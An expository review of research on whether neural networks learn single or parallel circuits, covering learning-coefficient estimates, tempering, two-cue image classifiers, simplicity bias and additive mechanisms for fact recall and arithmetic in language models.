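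average rise in loss = estimate × ln n / n.

With *p* = 53 and 80% of the questions used for training, n is about 2,250. If Panickssery and Vaintrob used the standard β, an estimate of 8*p* implies that sampling raised the loss by about 1.5, or by about 0.7 if their reported values follow their definition of the coefficient as twice λ. For comparison, guessing among 53 answers gives a loss of 4.0. The sampled networks would therefore have been much worse than the trained ones and could have lost several circuits.

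The same calculation for the memorizing networks at *p* = 25 gives a rise in loss of 3.1 or 6.2. Guessing gives a loss of 3.2, so the noise would have erased nearly everything the networks had memorized. The estimate clearly shows that memorized answers are more fragile than the general rule, but its exact value may be less informative about how many parameters those answers need.

Panickssery and Vaintrob expect the estimate to be independent of the number of circuits only for a middle range of regularization. With strong regularization, each circuit is small, and they expect the estimate to grow in proportion to the number of circuits. With weak regularization, the circuits are large, and they expect the estimate to stop being meaningful. These predictions come from a simple statistical model, not from measurements. If the predictions are right, researchers might be able to use the coefficient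 to count circuits in heavily regularized networks.

Other measures of volume have the same difficulty. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a method for estimating the probability that randomly chosen weights behave like a given trained network. In one example, a network counts as similar if its outputs are within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the original's. Removing one of two parallel circuits can change the outputs by less than that, so networks with one circuit or both could count as similar.

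### Following the coefficient during training

Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the coefficient at checkpoints during training. A partly trained network isn't at a minimum, so the sampling could move to weights with a lower loss. To prevent this, they allowed the weights to move only at right angles to the gradient at the start of sampling. They report that the estimate, calculated from training data alone, closely followed the test loss.

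One reader of their post doubted that the checkpoints showed the change from memorizing to generalizing. The test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the reader saw no clear sign of this in the coefficient. The coefficient did begin to rise faster, but the falling training loss might have caused that.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer test in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 53, using squared error and 100 random seeds. As the networks grokked, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy rose sharply. Training accuracy barely changed, so better performance on the training data probably doesn't explain the fall.

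The estimate and the average curvature rose and fell together until the networks had generalized. The estimate then kept falling before it levelled off, while the average curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues think weight decay was still simplifying the networks while making the loss more sensitive to the parameters that remained important.

Their formulas don't fully explain why the estimate falls. For a generalizing network with K hidden neurons, they predict

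λ = K(3*p* − 1)/2,

which gives about 81,000 for these networks. Their formula for memorizing networks gives at most *p*K/2, or about 27,000, partly because it treats the input weights as fixed. By these figures the coefficient should rise. Cullen and colleagues note that it would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct neurons. To bring it below 27,000, the network would have to use only about a third of them.

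The final estimates grew linearly with *p*, as in the 2023 experiment. But they also grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width generalized. Other researchers have found that simple networks of this kind usually learn every possible frequency, so the wider networks probably had more neurons for each frequency rather than more frequencies. If so, the coefficient rose even though the wider networks had no additional circuits. In the 2023 experiment, the coefficient changed little as the number of circuits increased.

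In the theory behind the coefficient, solutions with a lower coefficient take up a growing share of the low-loss region as training data increases. If most of that region generalizes, randomly chosen weights that fit the training data should generalize well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared random sampling with gradient-based training in networks with binary weights. Gradient-based training generalized better, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. The shrinking gap fits the theory, but a generalizing solution could take up more volume whether it contained one circuit or several.

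### Tempering

The estimator uses one noise level, set by the number of training examples. The noise level is called the temperature, by analogy with heating a physical system. In tempering, a researcher raises the temperature in stages to see which of the network's abilities survive. Tempering is the method Vaintrob recommends for making weakened versions of a network.

He models a network as a collection of circuits. Each circuit has a complexity, which is roughly the amount of information needed to specify it, and reduces the logarithm of the error by some amount. Both quantities add up across circuits. In *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, he defines a learning coefficient for each level of precision, which in this model comes to

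learning coefficient = complexity / reduction in log error.

A circuit is efficient if it needs few correctly set weights relative to how much it lowers the loss. The noise in tempering removes the least efficient circuits first, because they need many such weights but lower the loss only a little. According to *Memorization-generalization in practice*, the noise stops removing circuits once doing so would raise the loss by much more than the temperature.

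For modular addition, the model gives these orders of magnitude:

| Circuit | Complexity | Reduction in log error | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memorized answer | about 1 | about 1/*p*² | about *p*² |
| One frequency | about *p* | about 1 | about *p* |

A frequency needs more information than a memorized answer, but it helps with all *p*² questions instead of only one. The last column matches the growth that Panickssery and Vaintrob measured. It also suggests another reason why their estimate didn't depend on the number of circuits. Seven frequencies have seven times the complexity of one and reduce the log error by seven times as much, so the ratio stays the same.

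### What fails first and what is learned first

Tempering removes the least efficient circuits first, while training tends to produce the simplest circuits first, even if they are inefficient, so tempering is not training in reverse. Suppose a general rule has a complexity of 100 and reduces the log error by 5, while a narrow rule has a complexity of 20 and reduces it by 0.5. Training would probably produce the narrow rule first because it is simpler. Tempering would also remove the narrow rule first, because its learning coefficient is 40 and the general rule's is 20. In modular addition, a network likewise memorizes answers early in training and loses those memorized answers early in tempering.

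Vaintrob accepts that this description of training is too simple. If training always produced the simplest circuits, large networks would memorize everything and never grok. In modular addition, the frequencies are equally complex, and a network learns them at about the same time, often after it has memorized most of its training data.

We can't predict how hard a circuit is to learn from its efficiency, either. Some parity tasks have an efficient solution that ordinary training can't find in a reasonable time. When a network learns a polynomial, it learns a complicated term much faster if that term extends a simpler one it has already learned. Two polynomials can therefore have circuits of the same complexity and efficiency but take very different amounts of training. Tempering might show which circuits a trained network contains, but not the order in which it learned them.

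### Could tempering count circuits?

Vaintrob predicts that in a simple network, the coefficient will stay nearly constant over some ranges of temperature and change suddenly between them. Each flat stretch corresponds to circuits of one efficiency, and the coefficient changes once the noise has removed them all. On a logarithmic temperature scale, the length of each stretch measures how much those circuits together reduce the log error.

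A longer stretch could therefore mean more circuits, but Vaintrob notes that it could also mean larger ones. The loss has the same ambiguity.

Repeating the tempering and checking which circuits survive each time could show whether a network has one generalizing circuit or several. If it has several equally efficient frequencies, random noise might remove different ones in different runs, which would not happen with a single strong circuit. But the noise might also weaken all the frequencies together. Vaintrob expects tempering to turn many circuits off only partly, because the temperatures at which different circuits fail may be close together. When he made these predictions, he knew of measurements only for modular addition and linear regression.

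A reader of *Memorization-generalization in practice* raised the more basic objection that changing the temperature in the sampling formula has the same effect as multiplying the loss by a constant, which doesn't change the learning coefficient. The objection is correct for the coefficient as defined in the limit where δ approaches zero, but at larger δ the measured exponent can depend on the scale.

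For example, suppose the loss is w₁² + 0.000001 × w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1. If δ is 0.001, the w₂ term is always tiny compared with δ, so only w₁ matters and the exponent is about 1/2. If δ is a billionth, both parameters matter and the exponent is 1. A tempering experiment measures how the exponent changes with δ, while the formal coefficient is only its limit as δ approaches zero.

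### Grades between memorizing and generalizing

Dmitry Vaintrob uses an invented task to illustrate the range between memorizing and generalizing. Each input is a string of ten letters from an alphabet of n letters, and the answer is 1 if the string starts with any prefix on a list and 0 otherwise. The list contains one prefix of one letter, n prefixes of two letters, n² of three letters, and so on up to n⁹ of ten letters. No listed prefix begins with another.

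There are n^(k−1) relevant prefixes of k letters, and each matches one string in n^k, so together they match 1/n of all strings. Each length therefore matters equally for accuracy but takes n times as much memory as the previous length. The table gives the figures for an alphabet of 100 letters.

| Prefixes stored | Total number stored | Share of strings answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer 0) | 0 | 10% |
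| One letter | 1 | 9% |
| Up to two letters | 101 | 8% |
| Up to three letters | 10,101 | 7% |
| Up to ten letters | about 10¹⁸ | 0% |

The one-letter prefix is a general rule that corrects 1% of all strings, while a ten-letter prefix is a single memorized string. A three-letter prefix is in between. It corrects only one string in a million, but it works on strings outside the training data, so it would count as generalizing on a held-out test. A program with limited memory should store the shortest prefixes first, and tempering should remove them last.

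The size of the training set limits how many of these grades a researcher can measure. With a million training strings, each three-letter prefix matches about one string. Learning a longer prefix would lower the training loss no more than memorizing one string, and most longer prefixes would not appear in the data.

No string matches more than one listed prefix, so each correct answer of 1 comes from a single stored prefix. The task therefore fits the single-circuit view, although its circuits range from very general to very specific. In modular addition, by contrast, several equally efficient circuits contribute to the same answer. Circuits can vary in efficiency under either view, so finding that they do wouldn't show whether they work in parallel.

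Vaintrob calls the task deliberately naive. He expects a language model to have millions of overlapping behaviours, so regular and irregular verbs would not appear as separate steps.

### Vaintrob's later criticism

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theory's central theorem but argues that real networks are often far from the conditions it requires. The theorem describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. For a network with many parameters, the amount of data needed for the theorem to apply could be exponentially large.

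The theory's distinctive predictions also hold only if some changes to the weights have exactly no effect on the loss. In the two-parameter example, the second term is a million times smaller than the first, but it still raises the final coefficient from 1/2 to 1. A real network only approximates the ideal solution, so such small terms are hard to avoid.

Vaintrob gives modular addition with squared error as a case where singular learning theory fails. Another analysis of that task found that the network behaves as if each neuron's input weights were drawn at random from a fixed distribution. To a first approximation, each neuron then adds a fixed amount to the coefficient, and that amount need not be a rational number, although the theory requires it to be. A fixed amount per neuron would also explain why Cullen and colleagues' estimates grew in proportion to the number of neurons, though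 they explain the growth using singular learning theory.

His other example is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory works if the less important parts of the matrix are exactly zero. In trained networks, their sizes tend to fall gradually instead, and treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong prediction for how loss and volume are related.

Vaintrob therefore prefers to call the estimate a heat capacity, a term from physics for how much a system's energy rises as it gets hotter. Here it means how much the loss rises as the noise increases. He still considers his results with Panickssery good evidence that the estimate reflects the complexity of what a network has learned. But their 2023 explanation for why extra circuits had no effect on the estimate depends on the exact shape of the low-loss region, so his criticism weakens it. The simpler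 explanation, that the noise was strong enough to remove circuits the network didn't need, doesn't depend on that shape.

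## Image classifiers with more than one usable cue

A photograph often contains several cues that are each almost enough to identify the object, such as a dog's ear and its snout. Once a network can answer correctly from one cue, learning another reduces the loss less. To study whether networks learn another cue anyway, researchers have built images with two known cues and removed parts of networks trained on ordinary photographs.

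### Digits averaged with patterns

In 2023, Vaintrob and Panickssery (then publishing as Nina Rimsky) built a task with two cues. One was a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The other was a coarse black-and-white pattern, generated at random and given a random label from 0 to 9. They averaged the pixels of a digit and a pattern with the same label, so either cue was enough to identify it.

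They trained a small convolutional network, a common design for image classification, only on these mixtures. It reached about 95% accuracy on the mixtures and over 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned both cues. The single-cue figures may understate how much it had learned, because it never saw an unmixed image in training.

The patterns had random labels, so the network could only memorize them. But if the same patterns recur with new digits, a circuit that recognizes them also helps on unseen mixtures, so it is a generalizing circuit by the definition used here.

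Vaintrob and Panickssery ran their main experiments on a version of the network with extra training on unmixed digits and patterns, which made the two circuits easier to measure. Quick checks suggested that the original network behaved similarly. Still, the extra training rewarded the network for handling each cue separately, so those experiments are weaker evidence about what training on mixtures produces.

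### Removing one cue from the weights

To remove one cue, Vaintrob and Panickssery looked for changes to the weights that would damage only that cue. They used the top eigenvectors of a matrix called the Hessian, which are the directions in the weights where the loss has the greatest curvature. To remove the patterns and keep the digits, the method has four steps:

1. Find the top directions for the loss on digits alone, and make them the rows of a matrix V.
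2. Find the top directions for the loss on patterns alone, and choose one of them, *v*.
3. Subtract the part of *v* that lies along the digit directions.
4. Move the weights a distance *t* along what is left.

As a formula, with I as the identity matrix,

change in weights = t × (I − VᵀV) v.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and the digit loss is sensitive only to the first. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), step 3 changes it to (0, 0.8), so only the second weight changes.

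As the weights moved, the loss on digits stayed almost flat while the loss on patterns rose steeply. The loss on mixtures also rose, but only to about a tenth of the loss on patterns. The method could also remove the network's ability to use the digits and keep its ability to use the patterns.

If the network had used the patterns only as a backup for the digits, removing them would not have raised the loss on the mixtures. The rise therefore suggests that both cues contributed to the intact network's answers. However, moving the weights may have made the pattern circuit push the output toward wrong labels instead of disabling the circuit, which would also raise the loss.

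The digit loss stays flat partly because step 3 removes the directions that affect digits most. But enough of *v* remained to ruin the patterns, so the two circuits depend on at least partly different directions in the weights. They could still share directions outside V, and Vaintrob and Panickssery claim independence only for the top directions. Separate weights also don't guarantee that the circuits make mistakes on different images, which is the kind of independence the odds rule requires.

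This method requires a separate dataset for each cue. Vaintrob and Panickssery also tried to find circuits without such datasets, using a modular addition network. They moved its weights away from the trained solution until a circuit failed. The circuits still looked intact after the weights had moved 10 units, but one had broken after 15. They thought this version of the method was the least likely to work on large models.

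### Why a second cue still lowers the loss

The researchers had expected to find a direction that removed one cue without changing the loss on mixtures. In a follow-up post, *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, they use a calculation to explain why they didn't. Suppose each circuit is certain of the label on 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and the two circuits' hard images are independent. A guess has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so one circuit alone has an average loss of 0.23. Together, the circuits have to guess on only 1% of images, so the average loss is 0.023.

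In this example, a circuit that doesn't recognize an image adds nothing, so the circuits never cancel each other out. A third circuit would again divide the loss by ten. The average loss can therefore fall by a constant factor per circuit even when each circuit fails on some images, provided that it adds nothing on those images instead of making confident mistakes.

Vaintrob and Panickssery found that when a network uses only one cue, the loss still slopes down towards a solution that uses both, a shape they call "sloped canyons". Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss further by adding the second cue, which would not be possible if one cue were enough to minimize the loss.

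They therefore expect a network to learn two about equally complex cues, at least partly. They also expect training to favour circuits that the network can learn one at a time. Two circuits that each need 10 correct parameters should be easier to learn than a single rule that needs 15 at once, even though the two circuits need 20 in total.

In the mixed-image task, each cue depended on roughly 100 parameters, and the network learned both at similar rates. But the researchers deliberately matched the cues, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one cue is much easier than the other.

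### Modules that vote

Researchers can also train a network to form separate circuits. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) assigned each neuron a position in space and penalized each connection in proportion to its length and the size of its weight. During training, they also swapped neurons within a layer when that shortened the connections.

With this method, a network trained on addition modulo 59 developed three parallel modules. Removing one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects individual errors.

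The comparison with voters is loose, because three voters who were each usually right would still do well after losing one. With one module removed, the other two did much better than the 1.7% expected from guessing, but the network needed all three to do well. In this respect, the modules resemble the frequencies in modular addition, which each leave some wrong answers close to the right one. The penalty on connections may also have removed any module the network could do without. The experiment therefore supports the idea of parallel evidence, but not the idea that networks learn a second cue when the first is enough.

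### One feature per network

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) gives a theory of why a network might learn only one of two equally good cues. Allen-Zhu and Li call it the multi-view theory because an image can show several features of the same object. For example, a car may be recognizable from its wheels or its headlights.

In their simplest example, each of two classes has two features. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. Every image also has a faint trace of one feature from the other class.

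The network first learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Once it classifies those images with a large margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The other 10% are too few for it to learn the second feature, so it then memorizes them using random details. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new images. This matches the single-circuit view, since the network classifies each training image using either one general feature or memorized details.

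The random starting weights determine which feature a network learns. If a researcher trains several networks separately and averages their outputs, the ensemble is likely to include both features. For a simple two-layer network, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a large enough ensemble has about one-fiftieth the test error of a single network.

They also prove that one network can do as well as the ensemble if it trains on the ensemble's outputs instead of the true labels, a technique called distillation. For example, if a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, an ensemble that detects cats' eyes gives "cat" a small score. The network has to learn to detect cats' eyes too to reproduce that score.

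Allen-Zhu and Li compared these kinds of training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows test accuracy for two residual networks, a common type of image classifier.

| Training | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| Ten networks trained separately, with averaged outputs | 76.9% | 81.1% |
| Ten networks trained together as a sum | 68.9% | 73.2% |
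| One network trained to match the ensemble | 73.7% | 79.0% |

Training ten networks together, with their outputs summed, gave worse results than training one, even though the combined model had ten times as many weights. In some wider networks, joint training helped slightly, but the separately trained ensemble was still better. A shortage of weights therefore doesn't explain why a single network misses useful features. Distillation also shows that a single network can learn more than it does from the labels alone.

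The researchers then checked whether photographs offer several views. They gave new networks only some of the output channels from a middle layer of a trained network, where each channel responds to different visual features. One type of network reached 76.9% accuracy with an eighth of the channels and 79.1% with all of them. Heatmaps showed that ten separately trained networks relied on different parts of the same car.

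These results show that several cues are usable, but not how many each network uses. If a class has more than two features, Allen-Zhu and Li expect each network to learn some of them. Ensembles could therefore improve accuracy even if every network already combined several generalizing circuits.

### Removing layers from residual networks

Ablation can test whether a single network contains something like an ensemble. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this by deleting layers from trained image classifiers. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input:

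output of block i = input + fᵢ(input).

A signal can either pass through or skip each block, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, whereas an ordinary layered network has only one.

Deleting any one layer from an ordinary 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, deleting most single blocks made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the image's resolution had a modest effect. The error rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more blocks. After ten deletions, only about a thousandth of the paths remained, but the error was still around 20%.

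Veit and colleagues conclude that residual networks behave like ensembles, though "not strict ensembles". *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) further supports this by reporting that a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. This shows that a shallow, branching network can match a deep one, but not that the deep one works in the same way.

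*On residual network depth* (2025) reviews the debate, which is still open, and describes earlier work in which wide, shallow residual networks outperformed very deep, thin ones, suggesting that extra layers in a very deep network bring little benefit. If so, removing one layer might do little harm because that layer contributed little, not because other circuits supplied the same answer.

The paths are also not circuits in the sense used here, because all 2⁵⁴ of them share the same 54 blocks. Each block is nonlinear, so its response to a sum of inputs isn't the sum of its responses to each, and the final logit doesn't divide exactly into one contribution per path.

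Veit and colleagues measured error rates, not margins, so the deleted blocks could have been supplying parallel evidence, making small corrections to a single estimate, or doing work that later blocks could do instead. Applying the double-ablation test to the margin on each image could help distinguish these possibilities.

### When the easiest cue wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the clearest evidence that networks ignore usable cues. They made images by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always went with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. The photographs alone were enough for one network to reach 95.4% accuracy.

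Four kinds of network learned this task perfectly, but all of them used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues replaced the digits at random, the networks did no better than guessing. Replacing the photographs left even the logits essentially unchanged, so the photograph contributed essentially nothing to the margin. This is much stronger evidence for a single circuit than unchanged accuracy would be.

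Shah and colleagues found the same preference on artificial data, where they could define a cue's simplicity exactly, as the fewest straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. A network given one simple cue and 249 complex ones used only the simple cue. In another test, networks still relied on the simple cue even though it was right only 95% of the time and each complex cue was always right. They reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the examples where the simple cue failed. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

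Ensembles didn't solve the problem. One cue was easier for every network to learn, so every member of the ensemble learned it and ignored the complex cues. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, different networks learn different features by chance because the features are equally easy to learn.

These datasets are artificial, and the gap between the cues is large. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated this extreme preference on partly synthetic data because a "feature" is hard to define in ordinary images. The results show that a network can ignore a second sufficient cue, but not how often this happens with photographs.

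### How one cue slows the learning of another

Cross-entropy loss helps explain why networks neglect cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. This happens because examples the network already gets right contribute little gradient.

A two-class calculation shows the size of the effect. Before training, the probability of the right answer is 0.5, so a cue that is always right gets an average training signal of 0.5. Now suppose the network has learned another cue that is right on 99% of examples, with odds of 99 to 1. The average signal for the second cue falls to

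0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02,

about 25 times less. Half of what remains comes from the 1% of examples that the first cue gets wrong. If the network memorizes those examples, most of that half disappears too. The second cue therefore has to compete with memorization as well as with the first cue.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the two classes, but only one after a slight shift let a line separate them by a small margin. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not make the network use both again. The paper also proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

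Its proposed remedy replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. In the example with points on a plane, this led the network to use both coordinates. But the penalty also stops the margin from growing, so a network trained this way could use two cues without having a lower loss than a network that uses one.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) suggests that the margin is not the only reason networks prefer shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in most of the training data but not elsewhere. In linear networks, shortcuts that came from an imbalance in the training data corresponded to features that the network learns fastest. The network still preferred these features when the researchers controlled its margin. The researchers found similar behaviour in a small nonlinear network and in ResNet-18, so limiting the margin may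 not be enough to make a network use its other cues.

The optimizer may also matter. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between features as well established and compares optimizers to see which effects they share. It notes that a network can fit its training data, learn a useful signal and memorize noise at different rates, so high training accuracy doesn't show which cue the network learned.

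### Preferring a cue is not the same as using only that cue

Many tests of image classifiers put two cues in conflict, for example by combining one object's shape with another's texture. If the network usually chooses the texture's class, researchers may conclude that it is biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this conclusion for networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. The texture in these test images also contains colour and pieces of shape, and it often covers the background as well as the object.

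A conflict test also can't show how much the weaker cue contributes. Suppose texture adds 5 to the margin and shape adds 4. When they conflict, the network follows texture every time, by a margin of 1, although shape supplies nearly half of the total when they agree. Suppressing one cue at a time, as the 2025 paper does, is closer to ablation and can show that a network uses both.

Results may also depend on the kind of image. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes between the roles simplicity bias plays in different tasks and notes that earlier measures relied on carefully controlled datasets. Results from images of digits placed above cars therefore may not hold for ordinary photographs.

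### When to expect one cue or several

The experiments and theories disagree less than they first appear to, because they cover different conditions:

| Cues available | Likely result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One is much simpler and nearly always right | The network uses only the simple cue | A digit above a photograph |
| They are equally easy, and either covers most images | The network learns one by chance and memorizes the exceptions | The two-feature theory |
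| They are similarly complex, and the network learns each gradually | The network learns both | Digits averaged with patterns |
| Each leaves many answers uncertain | The network needs several | Modules in modular addition |

The second and third rows are the hardest to reconcile because the cues are about equally difficult in both. One possible explanation is that a network learns the digits and patterns in many small pieces. It may recognize some patterns while still confusing others, so the digit can still help on some images. By contrast, in Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a single feature covers 90% of the images as soon as the network learns it, so little gradient remains for learning the second feature.

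Researchers could test this explanation on Vaintrob and Panickssery's task by training only on mixtures and varying the number of patterns, which would make the patterns easier or harder to memorize. For each number of patterns, they could randomly replace the digit, the pattern or both, and measure the change in margin on each image. If the explanation is right, the network should use both cues when there are many patterns to memorize, and the digit should contribute less as the patterns become easy enough to learn first.

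## Language models: recalled facts, arithmetic and next-word prediction

Predicting the next word is also a classification task. The classes are the tokens (words and word fragments) in the model's vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and the correct token has a separate margin over each wrong one. Two circuits can therefore both support the correct token while ruling out different alternatives, as the frequencies do in modular addition.

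The average loss is less informative for next-word prediction than for images or sums. Most sentences have several reasonable continuations, so even an excellent model often gives the actual next word a probability well below 1. Its average loss therefore stays far above the level at which an extra circuit could reduce it a hundredfold. Facts and sums are easier to study because they usually have only one right continuation. The models in the studies below all date from 2024 or earlier.

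### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how language models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact and tested them mainly on Pythia-2.8b. They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits, and it usually ranked first.

For each component, they measured the direct contribution to the logits at the last word of the prompt. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the words it reads from, so they could also split each head's contribution by its source. They found four mechanisms:

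- **Subject heads** read from "Colosseum" and raise the logits of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** read from "country" and raise the logits of many countries.
- **Mixed heads** read from both and do both jobs.
- **Blocks of neurons** also raise the logits of many countries, without favouring the right one.

Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the blocks of neurons 30%, excluding several components that worked against the answer. The boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary. Chughtai and colleagues called a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject was, on average, more than ten times its contribution from the relation.

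Subject heads respond to the subject even when the question is about something else. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". Relation heads depend little on the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with those from a prompt about a different athlete, the model named the right sport about as well as before.

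Chughtai and colleagues call this kind of computation additive. Several components must each raise the right answer's logit, and each must also raise the logits of a different set of other words. Their sum must favour the right answer, even if some components alone would not rank it first. Requiring the components to differ excludes a model that adds two identical components and only becomes more confident.

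They then removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. The losses in the table are calculated from the percentage changes they published.

| Kind of fact | Intact loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without blocks of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2.41 | 3.03 | 3.97 |
| Country a landmark is in | 0.51 | 1.79 | 4.13 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
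| Capital of a country | 1.41 | 2.36 | 4.32 | 2.69 | 4.55 |
| Main nutrient in a food | 1.60 | 4.65 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 4.63 |

Across the eight reported kinds of fact, removing a mechanism multiplied the loss by between 1.1 and 8.1. These factors don't count against parallel circuits, even though they are much smaller than a hundred, because the losses before removal were too high for the hundredfold estimate to apply. A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.6 for the right answer.

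These are all single removals. Chughtai and colleagues removed only the direct contributions, so that later components could not compensate. Direct contributions add up by design, apart from the final rescaling, so removing two together would reduce the logit by their sum. We would learn something new from a joint removal only if it removed the components entirely, including their effects on later layers.

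The mechanisms also share earlier steps. Subject heads and mixed heads both read facts that early layers have already looked up, so a mistake in that lookup would cause errors in both. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head also favoured the right sport for each athlete. When the researchers stopped the relation words from reading the subject, this head favoured the same set of sports for every athlete, so its support for the right sport had come from the subject.

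### How two weak mechanisms identify one word

An invented example shows why the sum is so much better than its parts. Suppose subject heads add 8 to the logits of "Italy" and ten other words about the Colosseum, while relation heads add 8 to the logits of "Italy" and 50 other countries. Neither set of heads changes the logits of another 50,000 words.

| Mechanisms left | Margin of "Italy" over "Rome" | Margin of "Italy" over "Spain" | Loss |
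|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 8 | 0.025 |
| Subject heads only | 0 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Relation heads only | 8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 10.8 |

Only "Italy" gets support from both the subject heads and the relation heads. Subject heads can't separate it from "Rome", and relation heads can't separate it from "Spain". As in modular addition, the double-ablation test is misleading when applied to the total loss (it gives 3.3 for the loss and −3.9 for its logarithm) but correct when applied to the margin between "Italy" and each other word.

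A researcher who measures only one margin can miss a circuit. The relation heads would seem useless in a comparison of "Italy" with "Spain", because they raise both words' scores equally. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of Wang and colleagues' study of "Mary" and "John". The margin between the two names shows how the model favors the correct one, but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

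Chughtai and colleagues also describe a toy network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. A multiple of 6 gets a total of 0.5, so the network outputs "yes". If either circuit is removed, the total is never above −0.5, and the network always outputs "no". For a multiple of 6, removing either circuit lowers the total by 1 whether or not the other is present, but accuracy alone would make both look like essential steps in a chain.

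They suspect that models in general tend to add up the outputs of several simple circuits because this takes fewer consecutive steps than using one complicated circuit. Their experiments show this pattern for a small set of facts but don't test the explanation.

### Arithmetic with many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that language models use to answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and all four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of Llama3-8B's 16 middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on one operation.

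Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule and call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

No single rule needs to identify the answer. A rule that favours answers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 whole numbers. If another rule favours answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third rule could separate 158 from the other two. Some neurons don't favour any answer directly. Those that respond to only one of the two input numbers often pass information to later layers, so they are better described as steps in a circuit than as circuits.

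Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule to zero and asked questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on questions the rule covered, and by less on other questions.

They then simultaneously removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same question. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

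Nikankin and colleagues showed that removing one rule does partial damage, while removing parts of several causes near-total failure. This counts against a single chain in which every rule is essential. But accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining rules kept their contributions, as with parallel evidence, or increased them, as with backup. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the contributions add up, and a double-ablation test that measures the margin could check this.

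They also compared 50 questions that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong answers had more associated rule neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The number of contributing neurons is therefore a poor guide to how strongly they support the right answer.

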